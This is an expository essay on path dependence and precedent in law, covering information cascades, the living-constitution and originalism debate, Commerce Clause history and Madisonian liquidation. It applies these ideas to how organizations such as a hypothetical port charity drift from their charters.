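An outcome is path dependent when the steps leading to it shaped it in some systematic way. The law professor Oona Hathaway, in *Path Dependence in the Law*, argues that a legal system built on precedent is path dependent by design. She divides the idea into three strands. The first, increasing returns, comes from economics. Each decision raises the probability that the next will take a particular form, much as each mile of Stephenson track made the next more likely. In the second, from biology, law changes in bursts, within limits set by its history. In the third, from rational choice theory, when several people choose among alternatives one step at a time, the order of the steps affects the outcome, as it did with the street cameras and the port charity's letters.

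Path dependence explains why an organization stays on a course better than it explains why the organization took that course in the first place. According to an article on the legal website FindLaw, economists use the term for systems with several stable states, where small differences at the start determine which one a system reaches. A charity whose first ruling happened to be strict could get stuck with strict rulings. Getting stuck can be a problem in itself. *Privacy Enforcement and Path Dependence* applies the idea to the US Federal Trade Commission and finds that developing privacy policy case by case, as the agency has done, closes off options. Even a new remedy, such as making a company destroy algorithms, can rely on the old theory of what counts as harm.

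Successive deciders may repeat a mistake even when each reasons well. Suppose trustees face the same question in turn. Each studies it privately, with a two-in-three chance of getting it right, and sees what earlier trustees decided but not why. The first relies on private study. If the second agrees, a third whose own study points the other way is outnumbered two to one and does best to go along. The fourth therefore learns nothing from the third's decision and is in the same position, as is everyone after that. Economists call this an information cascade. If both answers seemed equally likely at first, and trustees with evenly balanced evidence follow their own study, one cascade in five settles on the wrong answer, however many trustees join it. If they all voted independently instead, the chance of a wrong majority would fall towards zero as their number grew.

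*Stampede to Judgment* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) models appeals courts that each have some private information about how a supreme court reads the law and also see what other appeals courts have decided in similar cases. Each court combines the two using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. No appeals court has to follow another, but later courts can herd, relying more and more on earlier decisions and less on their own information. In the article's example, the US Supreme Court found a basic provision of a law unconstitutional after earlier rulings had upheld it.

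The model shows that careful, impartial people can converge on a mistake. It doesn't show how often they do, and a herd can form around a refusal as easily as around an approval. Written reasons should also make herding less likely, because they give a later trustee the first one's findings as well as the result. But precedent can discourage people from writing reasons. According to *The Path Dependence of the Law*, judges who see nothing new in a case have less need to justify their decision, which arguably makes them slower to notice that conditions have changed.

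Volokh describes two habits that can push this deference in one direction. The first is reserving scepticism for outliers. A judge who finds liability in four similar cases quickly concludes that everything between them is covered, and looks hard only at a case that is very different from the rest. In a gradual series, no case is very different from the last, so none gets that scrutiny. The second habit is remembering a principle but forgetting its limits. Copyright, trademark and similar laws each let somebody own a kind of expression, with restrictions that vary from law to law. Volokh thinks some people therefore remember only the idea these laws share, that it is fine to own information. The port charity's minutes show the same pattern. Every stated reason included "livelihoods", but "people who work in the port" dropped out at the fourth.

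Precedent doesn't always have this much influence. Adrian Vermeule, reviewing Michael Gerhardt's *The Power of Precedent*, reports Gerhardt's view that precedent constrains judges only to a limited extent, especially in hard cases at the Supreme Court. But those cases have able lawyers on both sides and wide publicity. A board considering its fortieth grant of the year has neither, so I expect precedent to count for more there.

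### A simple model of drift

The push and the lack of correction can go into one equation. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let $x(t)$ be the distance, after $t$ decisions, between the organization's reading of its charter and whichever baseline one has chosen. A distance of 1 means that an informed outsider would call the reading plainly wrong. Each decision adds a push $b$. Each decision also closes a fraction $w$ of the existing gap, where $w$ is the weight that the deciders give to rereading the text:

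$$x(t+1) = (1-w)\,x(t) + b$$

With $b = 0.01$ and $w = 0.1$, $x$ climbs to 0.1 and levels off. At that distance, rereading removes 0.01 with each decision, the same amount the push adds. In general, $x$ levels off at $b/w$. With $w = 0$, nothing offsets the push, so $x$ reaches 1.0 after 100 decisions and keeps growing.

| Weight on the text ($w$) | Where $x$ levels off | $x$ after 100 decisions |
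|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| 0 | never | 1.00 |

Even a modest weight on the text keeps the drift small, but cannot eliminate it while the push lasts. If the push stops, an organization with $w = 0.1$ loses half of its remaining drift in about seven decisions. With $w = 0$, the drift remains, so replacing the staff responsible for the push would not undo it.

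Real decisions also vary at random. Suppose each one includes a random error that averages zero and is typically 0.05 in size, five times the push. With $w = 0$, about 58 decisions in 100 move outward and 42 inward, so the minutes would look like ordinary back and forth. Over 100 decisions, the average drift across many such organizations is still 1.0, but a single organization will typically be about 0.5 above or below that. The total push exceeds the typical accumulated error only after about 25 decisions. An organization with no push would typically end up about 0.5 from its baseline in one direction or the other, so a single case of moderate drift is weak evidence of a push.

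With $w = 0.1$, the errors fade instead of accumulating. The reading fluctuates around 0.1, typically by about 0.11, and is stricter than the baseline roughly a fifth of the time.

The equation is probably too optimistic because it holds $b$ and $w$ constant. If a wider mandate brings in more staff and recipients who want it wider still, the push grows with the distance, say to $b + cx$. Then $x$ levels off at $b/(w-c)$. With $c = 0.05$, that is 0.2, double the earlier figure. If $c$ is as large as $w$, $x$ never levels off. Daughety and Reinganum's work on herding courts suggests that $w$ may also fall as precedents accumulate.

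### When biased judges improve the law

Case-by-case change can also improve the law, even when judges are biased. The judge and scholar Richard Posner proposed that the common law converges on efficient rules. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2005) examined this idea in a model where judges have personal biases and changing a precedent burdens them. They found that the law converges on efficient rules only in very special circumstances, but that under more plausible conditions it still improves on average.

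*The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) focuses on how judges distinguish precedents. An early judge makes a rule slanted by that judge's policy preferences. A later judge who dislikes the results can, with some effort, distinguish the precedent by making the outcome depend on an additional fact. The second judge may be just as biased as the first, but the law now includes a relevant fact that it previously left out. If judges lean in different directions, their biases tend to offset one another over many such changes.

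A simplified version of the port charity example shows the two effects separately. In it, each request has two scores from 0 to 1, one for the applicants' need and one for their connection to the port, and every combination is equally common. The best reading of the charter supports a grant when the scores add up to at least 1, which half of all requests do. The first board looks only at need and, being generous, sets the threshold at 0.4, although 0.5 would produce the fewest mistakes.

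A second board keeps that dividing line and also tests applicants' connection on each side of it. An even-handed board would require a connection of at least 0.3 from the needier applicants and at least 0.8 from the others. A strict board sets both thresholds 0.1 higher, and a generous board sets them 0.1 lower.

| Rule | Requests approved | Wrong grants | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First board, generous, need only | 60% | 18% | 8% |
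| Second board strict | 40% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Second board generous | 60% | 12.5% | 2.5% |

Mistakes fall from 26% of requests to 15% whichever board comes second, because connection is useful information. But a generous second board still approves 60% of requests, as before. If strict and generous boards are equally common, the approval rate over many questions averages the correct 50%. If every board is generous, the rate stays at 60%, and most of the remaining mistakes are wrong approvals. In the drift model, opposed biases mostly add to the random error, while a shared bias adds to $b$.

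A shared bias also weakens the motive for change. In Gennaioli and Shleifer's account, diverse views help the law evolve because distinguishing a precedent takes effort, and someone must dislike the present rule enough to make that effort. A board that is happy with the first board's results has less reason to add the test of connection, and may leave the crude rule in place. It may even make the rule cruder, as the port charity's trustees did in their fourth decision.

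The condition that biases differ is more plausible for courts than for many organizations. Governments of different parties appoint judges, whereas a charity's trustees tend to choose successors who share their enthusiasm for its work. Many copies of one AI model might share a bias even more completely. In a model of appellate judging, Guerriero (2009), in *Democracy, Judicial Attitudes and Heterogeneity*, finds that differing biases offset one another but make precedents volatile. An organization with properly divided trustees might therefore be fair on average but hard to predict.

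Gennaioli and Shleifer also judge law by its efficiency, not by its fidelity to a charter. If retraining welders did more good per pound than relieving poverty on the quay, a series of rulings that moved the port charity's money from poverty relief to retraining would be an improvement by their standard, even though it drifted from the charter's original meaning.

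## The living-constitution debate and how far it applies to organizations

Even if judges improve the law one distinction at a time, as Gennaioli and Shleifer argue, it does not follow that they have a right to change a founding text that way. American constitutional lawyers have debated that right for about a century, with living constitutionalists defending it and originalists denying it. An organization can borrow arguments from the living constitutionalists to defend years of its own precedents, but they wrote those arguments with courts in mind.

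### A constitution made of cases

David Strauss, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that American constitutional law is mostly common law. His argument appears in *Common Law Constitutional Interpretation* (1996), which the American Constitution Society's *It Is a Constitution We Are Expounding* (2009) excerpts. Lawyers who want to know what the Constitution requires on a disputed point look up past court decisions. The text plays a small part, and some settled doctrines fit it badly. The First Amendment says that "Congress" shall make no law abridging the freedom of speech, yet lawyers generally accept that it also binds the president and the courts.

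Strauss's reason for following precedent, which differs from his reason for following the text, is humility. If many people have reached a judgment in good faith, and it has held up over a long time and in varied circumstances, it probably contains more wisdom than one person's theory. This is only a presumption, so judges may abandon a practice if they are quite confident that it is wrong, or if they are less sure but think it terribly wrong. A recent decision that reaffirms and adapts an old line of cases counts for more than an old decision that nobody has reconsidered.

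The text is worth following because, on some questions, having a settled answer matters more than having the best one. A president's term lasts four years, and even people who would prefer six benefit from not having to fight about it. Strauss calls the text common ground. This explains why judges may overrule a precedent but never declare that a clause has expired.

Critics say that a living constitution lets judges do what they like. Strauss replies that precedent restrains them better than text does. A judge bound only by the words "equal protection of the laws" could order a massive redistribution of wealth, on the theory that the words promise protection from the market. A judge could also use the clauses on contracts and property to strike down much of the welfare state. The mass of decided cases keeps judges from doing either. Strauss thinks the text looks like a strong limit only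 because people picture judges who already follow precedent and use the text to fill the gaps.

This is not quite the originalists' position, because few of them would give a judge the bare words without any history. Strauss doubts that history would help much, because the record is often thin and the people who adopted a clause may have disagreed about it. A bigger gap in the argument, and one that matters for any young organization, is that precedent can't restrain a judge who has none. The port charity had only its charter to guide its first decision, on the dockers who were not yet poor, and that decision shaped everything that followed.

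### Free speech as the model case

Strauss's main example is the right to criticize the government. *Reason, the Common Law, and the Living Constitution* (Steilen 2011) examines this example in detail and disputes what it proves.

In Schenck v. United States (1919), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Socialist Party official who had helped distribute a fairly mild leaflet against the wartime draft. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the question was whether the words created "a clear and present danger" of harms that Congress could prevent. A week later the Court upheld a ten-year sentence for the politician Eugene Debs, who had praised draft resisters in a speech. Holmes also wrote that opinion but did not use the phrase.

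Later that year the Court heard the case of Jacob Abrams, an immigrant who had published leaflets against American intervention in Russia and thrown some out of a New York window. The majority upheld his conviction. This time Holmes dissented. He revived the phrase from Schenck and justified it on the new ground that the best test of an idea is whether it can win acceptance in competition with others. Justice Louis Brandeis joined the dissent and developed the argument in a 1927 opinion. Later majorities adopted it, though the Court retreated from it in the early Cold War. In Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the Court protected even the advocacy of lawbreaking, unless the speaker means to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

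None of this comes from the text of the First Amendment, and it is hard to derive from what people thought in 1791. In 1798, Congress made it a crime to publish malicious criticism of the government. Strauss concludes that the protection Americans now value developed through cases, as judges gradually learned which rules worked.

Steilen objects that in 1919 the precedents all favoured the government. A judge with the humility Strauss recommends would have followed Schenck and Debs and voted to uphold Abrams's conviction. Holmes instead made a bold philosophical argument. Steilen thinks common law judges have always reasoned like this at times, and that an accurate account of their method would be less comforting to people who distrust ambitious judges. Steilen seems right about 1919, but by 1969 judges had tested Holmes's argument for fifty years, so the outcome fits Strauss's account better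 than Holmes's original argument does.

The example is also flattering, as teaching notes from Pomona College point out. The rules on campaign donations developed in the same way, and many people think they turned out badly. A doctrine's survival through a long line of cases is some evidence that it works, but bad doctrines can survive too.

### Two centuries of "among the several States"

The Constitution gives Congress power to regulate commerce "with foreign Nations, and among the several States, and with the Indian Tribes". Congress's power under this clause has changed a great deal since 1787, although the wording has not.

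Gibbons v. Ogden (1824) arose because New York had granted a monopoly on steamboat travel in its waters, and Thomas Gibbons was running boats from New Jersey under a federal licence. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled for Gibbons. He read "commerce" to include navigation as well as buying and selling, and "among" the states to mean "intermingled with" them, so federal power did not stop at a state's border. But he also wrote that a list of powers "presupposes something not enumerated", and he left each state in control of commerce that was wholly inside it and had no effect on other states.

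The Court narrowed Congress's power over interstate commerce in United States v. E. C. Knight Co. (1895). The American Sugar Refining Company had bought its Philadelphia rivals and controlled about 98% of the country's refining, and the government sued under the Sherman Act. The Court held that refining was manufacture, which comes before commerce and is not part of it, and that an indirect effect on interstate trade was not enough to bring it under Congress's power. This put most activity in factories, mines and farms beyond Congress's reach. In 1918 the Court relied on the same distinction to strike down a law against shipping goods from factories that employed children.

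The distinction gave way in 1937, when the Court upheld a federal labour law for a steelmaker because a strike there would seriously disrupt interstate trade. Wickard v. Filburn (1942) went much further. Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, had permission under a federal quota to plant 11.1 acres of wheat and planted 23. The government fined him about $117 for the 239 extra bushels. Filburn argued that wheat for the farm's own use was not interstate commerce, but the Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that a farmer who grows wheat for home use buys less of it, and that the effect of many such farmers together would be "far from trivial". Congress could therefore regulate a local activity, "whatever its nature", if it had a substantial economic effect on interstate commerce. The opinion presented this as a return to Marshall's reading of the commerce power.

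For half a century, the Court found no private activity beyond that power. Then in United States v. Lopez (1995), it struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools. The government had argued that gun violence raises insurance costs, discourages travel and harms education, leaving workers less productive. Five justices thought this reasoning would let Congress regulate anything. They also quoted Marshall, this time on the power's limits.

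The Lopez majority narrowed Wickard without overruling it. The majority observed that the earlier substantial-effects cases had all involved economic activity and treated this as part of the rule, although Wickard had applied the rule to activity "whatever its nature". Mullins would recognize this as restrictive reinterpretation, which the port charity's trustees could also have used to avoid paying for the inland factory.

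National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius (2012) added another limit. Congress had required most Americans to have health insurance or pay a penalty. Five justices concluded that the commerce power lets Congress regulate what people are already doing, such as Filburn's wheat growing, but not require them to start doing something. A different majority upheld the penalty as a tax.

Lopez and Sebelius stopped Congress's commerce power from growing in two directions but left almost everything it already covered. Congress passed the school gun law again in 1996, adding a requirement that the gun had moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affected it, which is true of nearly every gun. In 2005 the Court applied Wickard to marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use.

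Strauss counts broad federal power among the successes of the common law method, and the history does show judges reusing and rereading old cases. But the change was not very gradual. In five years the Court went from upholding federal regulation of a steel company to upholding federal limits on wheat a farmer grew for his own use. Balkin (2012), in *The Roots of the Living Constitution*, attributes such jumps to politics. President Franklin Roosevelt's party kept winning elections and appointed justices who shared its view of federal power, and those justices then approved what it did. This fits Wickard better than the 1937 labour case, which the Court decided before Roosevelt had appointed any justices. But Roosevelt had just won 46 of the 48 states, so the election may still have influenced the Court.

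### The case for a fixed meaning

Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the result in Lopez, wrote that the Court's cases had "drifted far from the original understanding of the Commerce Clause". Originalists think this kind of drift is wrong even when the results are popular, mainly because of who had the authority to adopt the words.

Rehnquist (1976), in *The Notion of a Living Constitution*, gave a classic statement of that reason nineteen years before writing the majority opinion in Lopez. He accepted applying general words to things their drafters never foresaw, but he objected to a legal brief that asked a federal court to improve a prison because the other branches had failed to, and because the court was the "voice and conscience of contemporary society". In his view, judges may strike down laws only because they are enforcing a Constitution the people adopted. Judges who go beyond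 it become an unelected third house of the legislature. He also held that a legislature may leave a problem alone because the cure would cost too much or do more harm than the problem, and that its inaction does not pass the decision to the courts.

Rehnquist also thought judges had tried this before, with terrible results. In Dred Scott v. Sandford (1857), the Court held that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories. In Lochner v. New York (1905), it struck down a ten-hour limit on bakers' working day. Modern defenders of the living constitution think those judges added the wrong values, while Rehnquist thought they should not have added any. Lochner is the better example of judges adding values, since Chief Justice Roger Taney claimed in Dred Scott to be giving the Constitution's words the meaning they had when it was adopted.

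Justice Antonin Scalia put more weight on judicial discretion. In *Common-Law Courts in a Civil-Law System*, a 1995 lecture published by the Tanner Lectures on Human Values, he agreed with Strauss that constitutional law had become common law, but thought this was a disaster. The port charity closely fits a complaint he quoted from a nineteenth-century critic, that a judge "extends his precedents, which were themselves the extension of others", until a whole system of law exists without any legislator.

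Scalia looked for original meaning, not the drafters' private intentions, and did not want to read the words narrowly. For example, the First Amendment plainly protects handwritten letters, even though they are neither speech nor press. He objected that supporters of a living constitution cannot agree on whether majority opinion, the philosophy of John Rawls, or something else should guide its growth. Originalists also disagree, but they are all looking for the original meaning.

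A living constitution does not always expand rights. The Sixth Amendment gives defendants in all criminal prosecutions the right to confront the witnesses against them. In 1990 the Court allowed a frightened child to testify over closed-circuit television in an abuse case. Scalia, in dissent, accepted that most people would approve. But he argued that children were just as easily frightened in 1791, and that a court then could have used a screen. He thought the Court had let the right shrink because society had come to value it less.

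Lawrence Solum, a legal theorist, separates two claims that these arguments often combine. The first, which he defends in *The Fixation Thesis* (2015), is a claim about language and history that what a provision communicates was fixed when it was framed and ratified. For example, the Constitution promises the states federal protection against "domestic violence", which in 1787 meant riots and insurrection. The phrase now usually means abuse in the home, but nobody thinks the clause now refers to that. The second claim, the constraint principle, is that judges ought to follow the fixed meaning. This is a moral and political claim, so it needs support from arguments like Rehnquist's. A reader can accept the first claim and reject the second without contradiction.

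A fixed meaning can also be vague. Solum accepts that the text sometimes does not settle a question, and that judges must then develop rules it does not dictate. He calls this "construction" to distinguish it from interpretation.

### Original meaning without the original expectations

Jack Balkin, who teaches law at Yale, argues that a living constitution is compatible with fixed meaning. He holds that the text's original meaning binds later generations, but the way people at the time expected it to be applied does not. As Balkin explains in Slate, the Constitution bans "cruel and unusual" punishments, and Americans must use their own judgment, not that of 1791, about which punishments are cruel. On this view, "equal protection" means what it meant in 1868, but it can forbid segregated schools even though most people in 1868 did not expect it to.

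Separating meaning from expectation removes some of the apparent conflict, because many decisions that look like changes of meaning turn out to be new applications of an old one. It does not settle the hard cases, because people can disagree about what the old meaning was. Thomas thinks that "commerce" meant buying, selling and transporting goods. In *Commerce* (2010), Balkin argues that it covered social and economic exchange much more broadly, which would make most of the New Deal faithful to the original text. Both treat the original meaning as fixed, but they reach opposite conclusions about whether the Court drifted from it.

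Strauss (2012) sees a deeper problem with the distinction. If Americans need not follow what the framers believed they were enacting, he asks, following the legal scholar Michael Dorf, why must they follow the decisions the framers happened to put into words? Balkin answers in Slate that the framers expected their language, not their intentions, to control the future. That sounds like an appeal to the framers' expectations, the kind of authority Balkin has just rejected. Strauss's own answer seems better. Everybody can point to the words, whereas historians have to reconstruct the expectations and often disagree about them.

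To originalists who might worry that he leaves judges too free, Balkin replies that originalism doesn't constrain them much in practice either. Scalia accepted the New Deal's broad commerce power when he voted to uphold the federal ban on home-grown marijuana. Balkin thinks the real limits on judges are lawyers' shared ideas about what counts as a respectable argument, the justices in the middle of the Court who decide the close cases, and the elected politicians who choose new justices. The Court therefore rarely stays far from national opinion for long. Scalia considered this dangerous because, if the public decides that the Constitution means whatever it ought to mean, voters will want judges who share their views, and the majority will control the rights that were supposed to protect people from it.

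Courts elsewhere have adopted versions of the living approach more openly. In 1929 the London judges who heard Canada's final appeals decided that women were "persons" who could sit in the Canadian Senate, though the constitutional act of 1867 had not originally had that effect. Lord Sankey described the act as "a living tree capable of growth and expansion within its natural limits". Vicki Jackson, reviewing Strauss's book in Jotwell in 2011, prefers this image because a tree grows but stays rooted in one place. The European Court of Human Rights calls its founding convention a "living instrument". It used the phrase in Tyrer v. United Kingdom (1978), when it held that birching a fifteen-year-old on the Isle of Man was degrading punishment. The court drew partly on the penal standards that other European countries had come to accept.

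### The dead hand and the difficulty of amendment

Lawyers use the term "dead hand objection" for the question of why people should obey a text adopted by a generation that died two centuries ago. Thomas Jefferson raised it in a letter to James Madison in 1789 and proposed that every law lapse after 19 years, a figure he calculated from life expectancies. He thought a power of repeal was no substitute, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can keep a majority from using it.

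Strauss (2003), in *Common Law, Common Ground, and Jefferson's Principle*, takes the objection seriously but rejects letting laws expire as the remedy, because an even older law usually takes the place of one that lapses. If the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had expired after 19 years, the country would have gone back to the law of 1963, which most living Americans would have wanted even less. Strauss argues that the dead have no right to obedience, but that their precedents may contain useful experience and their text settles arguments. He is impatient with the idea that "we the people" of 1787 and of today are a single people governing itself, since relatively few Americans even descend from those who took part in the founding decisions.

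Originalists reply that the living can amend the Constitution, so it binds them only until enough of them agree to change it. An essay from the Cato Institute adds that judges swear an oath to support "this Constitution", not an improved one. Scalia argues that the purpose of a bill of rights is to bind future generations, because its drafters feared that those generations might value liberty less. Originalists could also point out that the justices who decided Wickard, like the framers, are dead. Strauss can answer that judges may overrule that decision, though the people who live under it cannot do so themselves.

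Amending the U.S. Constitution is very hard. Two-thirds of both houses of Congress normally have to propose a change, and three-quarters of the states, now 38 of the 50, have to approve it. Living constitutionalists often argue that a country that changes quickly cannot depend on such a slow procedure. Rehnquist thought the difficulty was right, because it should be hard for anyone to impose their values on everyone else by law, and no easier for a judge.

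Scalia denied that a living constitution was flexible. He argued that most of its growth had taken choices away from legislatures, which could no longer allow prayers at public school graduations or require voters to own property. This is a fair point about rights, but the commerce power is an exception. The changed reading of that power gave Congress more choices, and an amendment to do the same might have taken years. Scalia admitted there were a few such cases.

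The two sides also disagree about how the difficulty of amending a constitution affects what people do. American women won the vote nationwide through the Nineteenth Amendment in 1920, but Scalia thought campaigners today would go to court instead. If so, interpretation makes amendments rarer, which then becomes a reason for more interpretation. Strauss thinks little is lost, because amendments mostly confirm changes that have already happened. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have banned sex discrimination by government, failed, yet the courts came to review such discrimination strictly anyway. Jackson is less sure. In 2001 the Supreme Court upheld a citizenship law that treated unmarried mothers and fathers differently, and she suggests the amendment might have produced a firmer rule.

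### Testing the comparison

Strauss's defence depends on certain features of courts. Federal judges have life tenure and hear from both sides. They publish their reasons and any dissents, and over the years many different people examine the same question. The table compares these features with how organizations usually read their own charters.

| Condition | Federal courts | Company board | Government agency | Charity trustees |
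|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decider | Yes | No, directors judge their own plans | Rarely, though a court may review the result | No, trustees judge their own grants |
| Opposing parties | Yes | Only if a shareholder sues | Sometimes, in hearings and public comments | Rarely, usually only the applicant |
| Published reasons | Usually | Rarely | Often | Rarely |
| Dissents | Published | At most in private minutes | Published by some commissions | At most in private minutes |
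| Many deciders over time | Yes | Few, and they often choose their successors | Yes, under successive governments | Few, and they often choose their successors |

The interpreter's independence matters most. In the commerce cases, the Court was deciding what Congress could do, and a justice who ruled for Congress gained no personal power. An organization interpreting its own charter is in the position Congress would have been in if it alone had decided what "among the several States" allowed. Congress would presumably have upheld the school gun law, since it had passed that law itself.

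Dissent may be the most underrated condition. The free speech doctrine that Strauss admires survived its first decades largely in minority opinions that later judges could read and adopt. If the Court had kept private minutes instead of publishing opinions, a lawyer in the 1930s could have learned that it had upheld several convictions, but not that Holmes had changed his mind. A trustee who loses a vote usually leaves no written dissent for the next board to read.

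The argument from accumulated wisdom also depends on decision-makers who think independently. Balkin doubts that even the Supreme Court meets this condition. State courts can try different answers to the same question and see which ones last, but once the Supreme Court has ruled, every lower court must follow, so the answer doesn't reflect the independent views of many judges. Balkin argues that the Court stays in touch with the country because elected politicians appoint its members. A charity board that recruits its own successors has neither the independent decision-makers that Strauss's argument requires nor the outside appointments that Balkin relies on. Forty decisions by the same seven people, each relying on the last, are much weaker evidence that an interpretation is sound than forty decisions by different courts.

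Agencies come closest to meeting the conditions. Many publish their interpretations, some have commissioners from both parties, and since 2024 federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute just because it is reasonable. Companies and charities can also be taken to court, but someone has to bring the case, and the people who benefit from a broad reading won't. The people who lose may not know enough to sue, as when families never hear that the port charity spent its money on welding machines.

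The other half of Strauss's theory, that the text serves as common ground, applies quite well to organizations. Donors, staff and regulators may disagree about almost everything and still accept the charter's words. But this is a reason to stay close to the text, not to let precedent replace it. It also works best when the text is specific, since people can settle an argument by citing "residents of the port" but rarely by citing "benefit humanity."

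Jefferson's objection is weaker against a private charter than against a constitution. Nobody is born subject to the port charity. Its trustees volunteered, and its donors gave money for a stated purpose, so the donors have a claim to see that purpose followed that does not depend on a right to govern anyone.

The argument from necessity is weaker too, because many organizations can amend their charters fairly easily. A Delaware company normally needs a board proposal and the votes of a majority of its shares. In many American states, the board of a nonprofit without members can change the purposes alone, though money given for the old purposes may stay tied to them. An English charity usually needs the consent of its regulator, the Charity Commission. If the port charity's trustees believe that it should support factories inland, they can propose new wording and explain it to someone with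 the power to refuse. Reaching the same result through precedent lets them avoid giving that explanation, which may be part of its appeal.

Easy amendment could also help the trustees' case. If members can reverse a reading at the next annual meeting and choose not to, their silence might count as approval. But Jefferson's warning about repeal applies here too, because members can't reverse a reading they don't know about.

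Amendment is difficult for some organizations. Changing the treaty behind the World Bank or the United Nations requires agreement among many governments, and both bodies largely judge their own powers. An agency can't amend its own statute, so it may have good reason to read the old wording broadly to cover a new problem. But Rehnquist's answer is stronger for agencies than it was for the Constitution, because Congress can change a statute by an ordinary vote and may have left the wording alone on purpose.

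## When past practice settles a text, and how it is undone

If an unclear charter isn't amended, the people who work under it will answer many of the questions it leaves open through their actions. Some of these answers deserve nearly as much respect as the text, while others are only habits. American lawyers have developed tests for telling them apart, mostly for disputes between Congress and the president that seldom reach a court.

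### Madison's liquidation

James Madison, a principal drafter of the US Constitution, wrote in 1788 that every new law is "more or less obscure and equivocal" until a series of discussions and decisions settles its meaning. He called this "liquidating" the meaning, from a verb that then meant to make clear. In 2019 the law professor William Baude built a theory from this and other remarks by Madison and introduced it to a wider audience in *Constitutional Liquidation* on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

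*Madison's Waiver*, a published reply by Schwartz, describes the theory's three elements. First, the text must be unclear, since practice can explain a constitution but can't alter it. Second, there must be a course of deliberate practice, meaning repeated decisions by officials who debated what the text meant. Third, the practice must end in a settlement, in which the losing side more or less gives up and the public shows its approval, perhaps by re-electing officials who openly took the winning view.

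The port charity's trustees would pass the first test on their first decision, which was a borderline case of poverty. They would fail it on the inland factory, whose workers are plainly not "residents of the port", so no number of similar grants could establish that they are. They would also fail it on the dockers from the village up the coast, which is a little surprising because helping those dockers looked like the most natural extension of the first grant.

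### Madison and the bank

As a congressman in 1791, Madison argued that the Constitution gave Congress no power to charter a national bank. Congress chartered one anyway, for twenty years, and let the charter lapse in 1811. By 1815 Madison was president and a war had disrupted the currency. He vetoed a new bank bill on policy grounds but waived the constitutional question, explaining that all three branches had repeatedly recognized such a bank as valid and that the nation had shown it agreed. The next year he signed a bill creating the Second Bank of the United States.

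In an 1831 letter that Law & Liberty reproduces, Madison wrote that a long course of deliberate decisions was "evidence of the Public Judgment" and had to override individual opinions, including his own, but he did not concede that his 1791 argument had been wrong.

The bank meets Baude's first two tests well. The Constitution lets Congress do what is "necessary and proper" to carry out its other powers, a phrase vague enough to need settling, and both sides had argued about it at length. The settlement is less secure, because Madison stopped opposing the bank but some others on his old side did not. Madison attributed the 1811 vote against the bank to policy objections and said that a clear majority thought the bank constitutional. But Vice President George Clinton, who broke a tie in the Senate against the bank, gave constitutional reasons. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a renewal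 of the Second Bank's charter and argued that Congress's precedents were evenly split.

Schwartz instead asks what exactly the practice had settled. The bank's supporters in 1791 had defended it as an aid to financial administration, as a means to several listed powers, and as something any sovereign government could create. In 1816 they added that the country needed a uniform currency, but they did not agree on which clause gave Congress the power to provide it. Madison asked only whether members of Congress thought the bank constitutional, not why. The Supreme Court supplied the reasoning in McCulloch v. Maryland (1819), where Chief Justice John Marshall gave the political consensus some weight and then worked through the question as though it were new.

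So people can settle a result without settling what the text means. Schwartz's other example is Texas, which Congress annexed by ordinary legislation because supporters couldn't get the two-thirds of the Senate that a treaty needs. Nobody would undo the annexation today, but that is because so many people depend on it, and lawyers can learn little from it about when a treaty is necessary. Schwartz suspects that many supposed liquidations are like this. An organization should ask whether the same is true of its own precedents. If the port charity built a workshop because it misread its charter, the people who use the workshop are a reason to keep it open, but not to build another.

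Historians doubt that Madison had a worked-out theory. Rakove argues in *Madisonian Liquidation Unliquidated* that one brief mention in 1788 hardly shows that the subject deeply engaged Madison. Baude answers in *Liquidation, Then and Now* that constitutional lawyers aren't bound by Madison's level of interest. Charity trustees have even less reason to be, and they can use the test if it works.

### Historical gloss

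The main alternative to liquidation, known as "gloss", takes its name from a 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with the result but wrote that practice could sometimes add a "gloss" to the president's powers. The practice had to be long and unbroken, and Congress had to have known about it without objecting. Frankfurter thought the few earlier seizures that Truman's lawyers could cite fell well short of that standard.

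Bradley and Siegel (2020) compare gloss and liquidation in *Historical Gloss, Madisonian Liquidation, and the Originalism Debate*. Gloss requires a stable practice that the branches of government have stopped contesting, or never contested. It doesn't require officials to have debated the text or the public to have approved. Bradley and Siegel object to a narrow version of liquidation, in which early practice fixes the meaning for later generations. They think Baude's broader version avoids some of these problems because it is closer to gloss, but they still find problems with it, including that it is unclear how anyone could settle a question a second time.

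Gloss is also weak because it relies on treating silence as agreement. The usual argument is that rival branches guard their powers, so Congress would have objected if it disagreed. In *Historical Gloss and the Separation of Powers*, Bradley and Morrison (2012) show that this is unreliable, since members of Congress often care more about their party than about Congress, and no single member gains much by defending the institution. They still think practice can count, but they want lawyers who rely on it to explain why they do, whether that reason requires the other branch to have acquiesced, and how they know it did.

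The answers vary with the reason. Bradley (2017), in *Doing Gloss*, finds four that courts might have:

- respect for the constitutional views of other officials
- doubts about judges' own competence
- the conservative thought that long-lived arrangements probably work
- the interests of people who have relied on the practice

A court that defers to Congress's view needs evidence that Congress had one, while a court protecting reliance only needs to know who depended on the practice. Bradley thinks this difference helps explain why courts often demand less proof of acquiescence than their stated standards suggest.

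A contributor to the legal blog Balkinization (2025) adds that practice is most legitimate as a guide when it fits the constitution's basic purposes and design. That standard would exclude the inland factory even if nobody had complained about it. It helps less with the first docker grant, where the purpose was unclear.

### Practice that is secret, unopposed or self-serving

Secret practice can't settle a charter's meaning for outsiders under either approach, because people can't accept a reading they have never heard of. If the port charity kept its minutes secret for thirty years and then published them, donors would have had no chance to object during those years. The minutes might still be useful inside the charity, for example to show that the trustees treated similar applicants alike.

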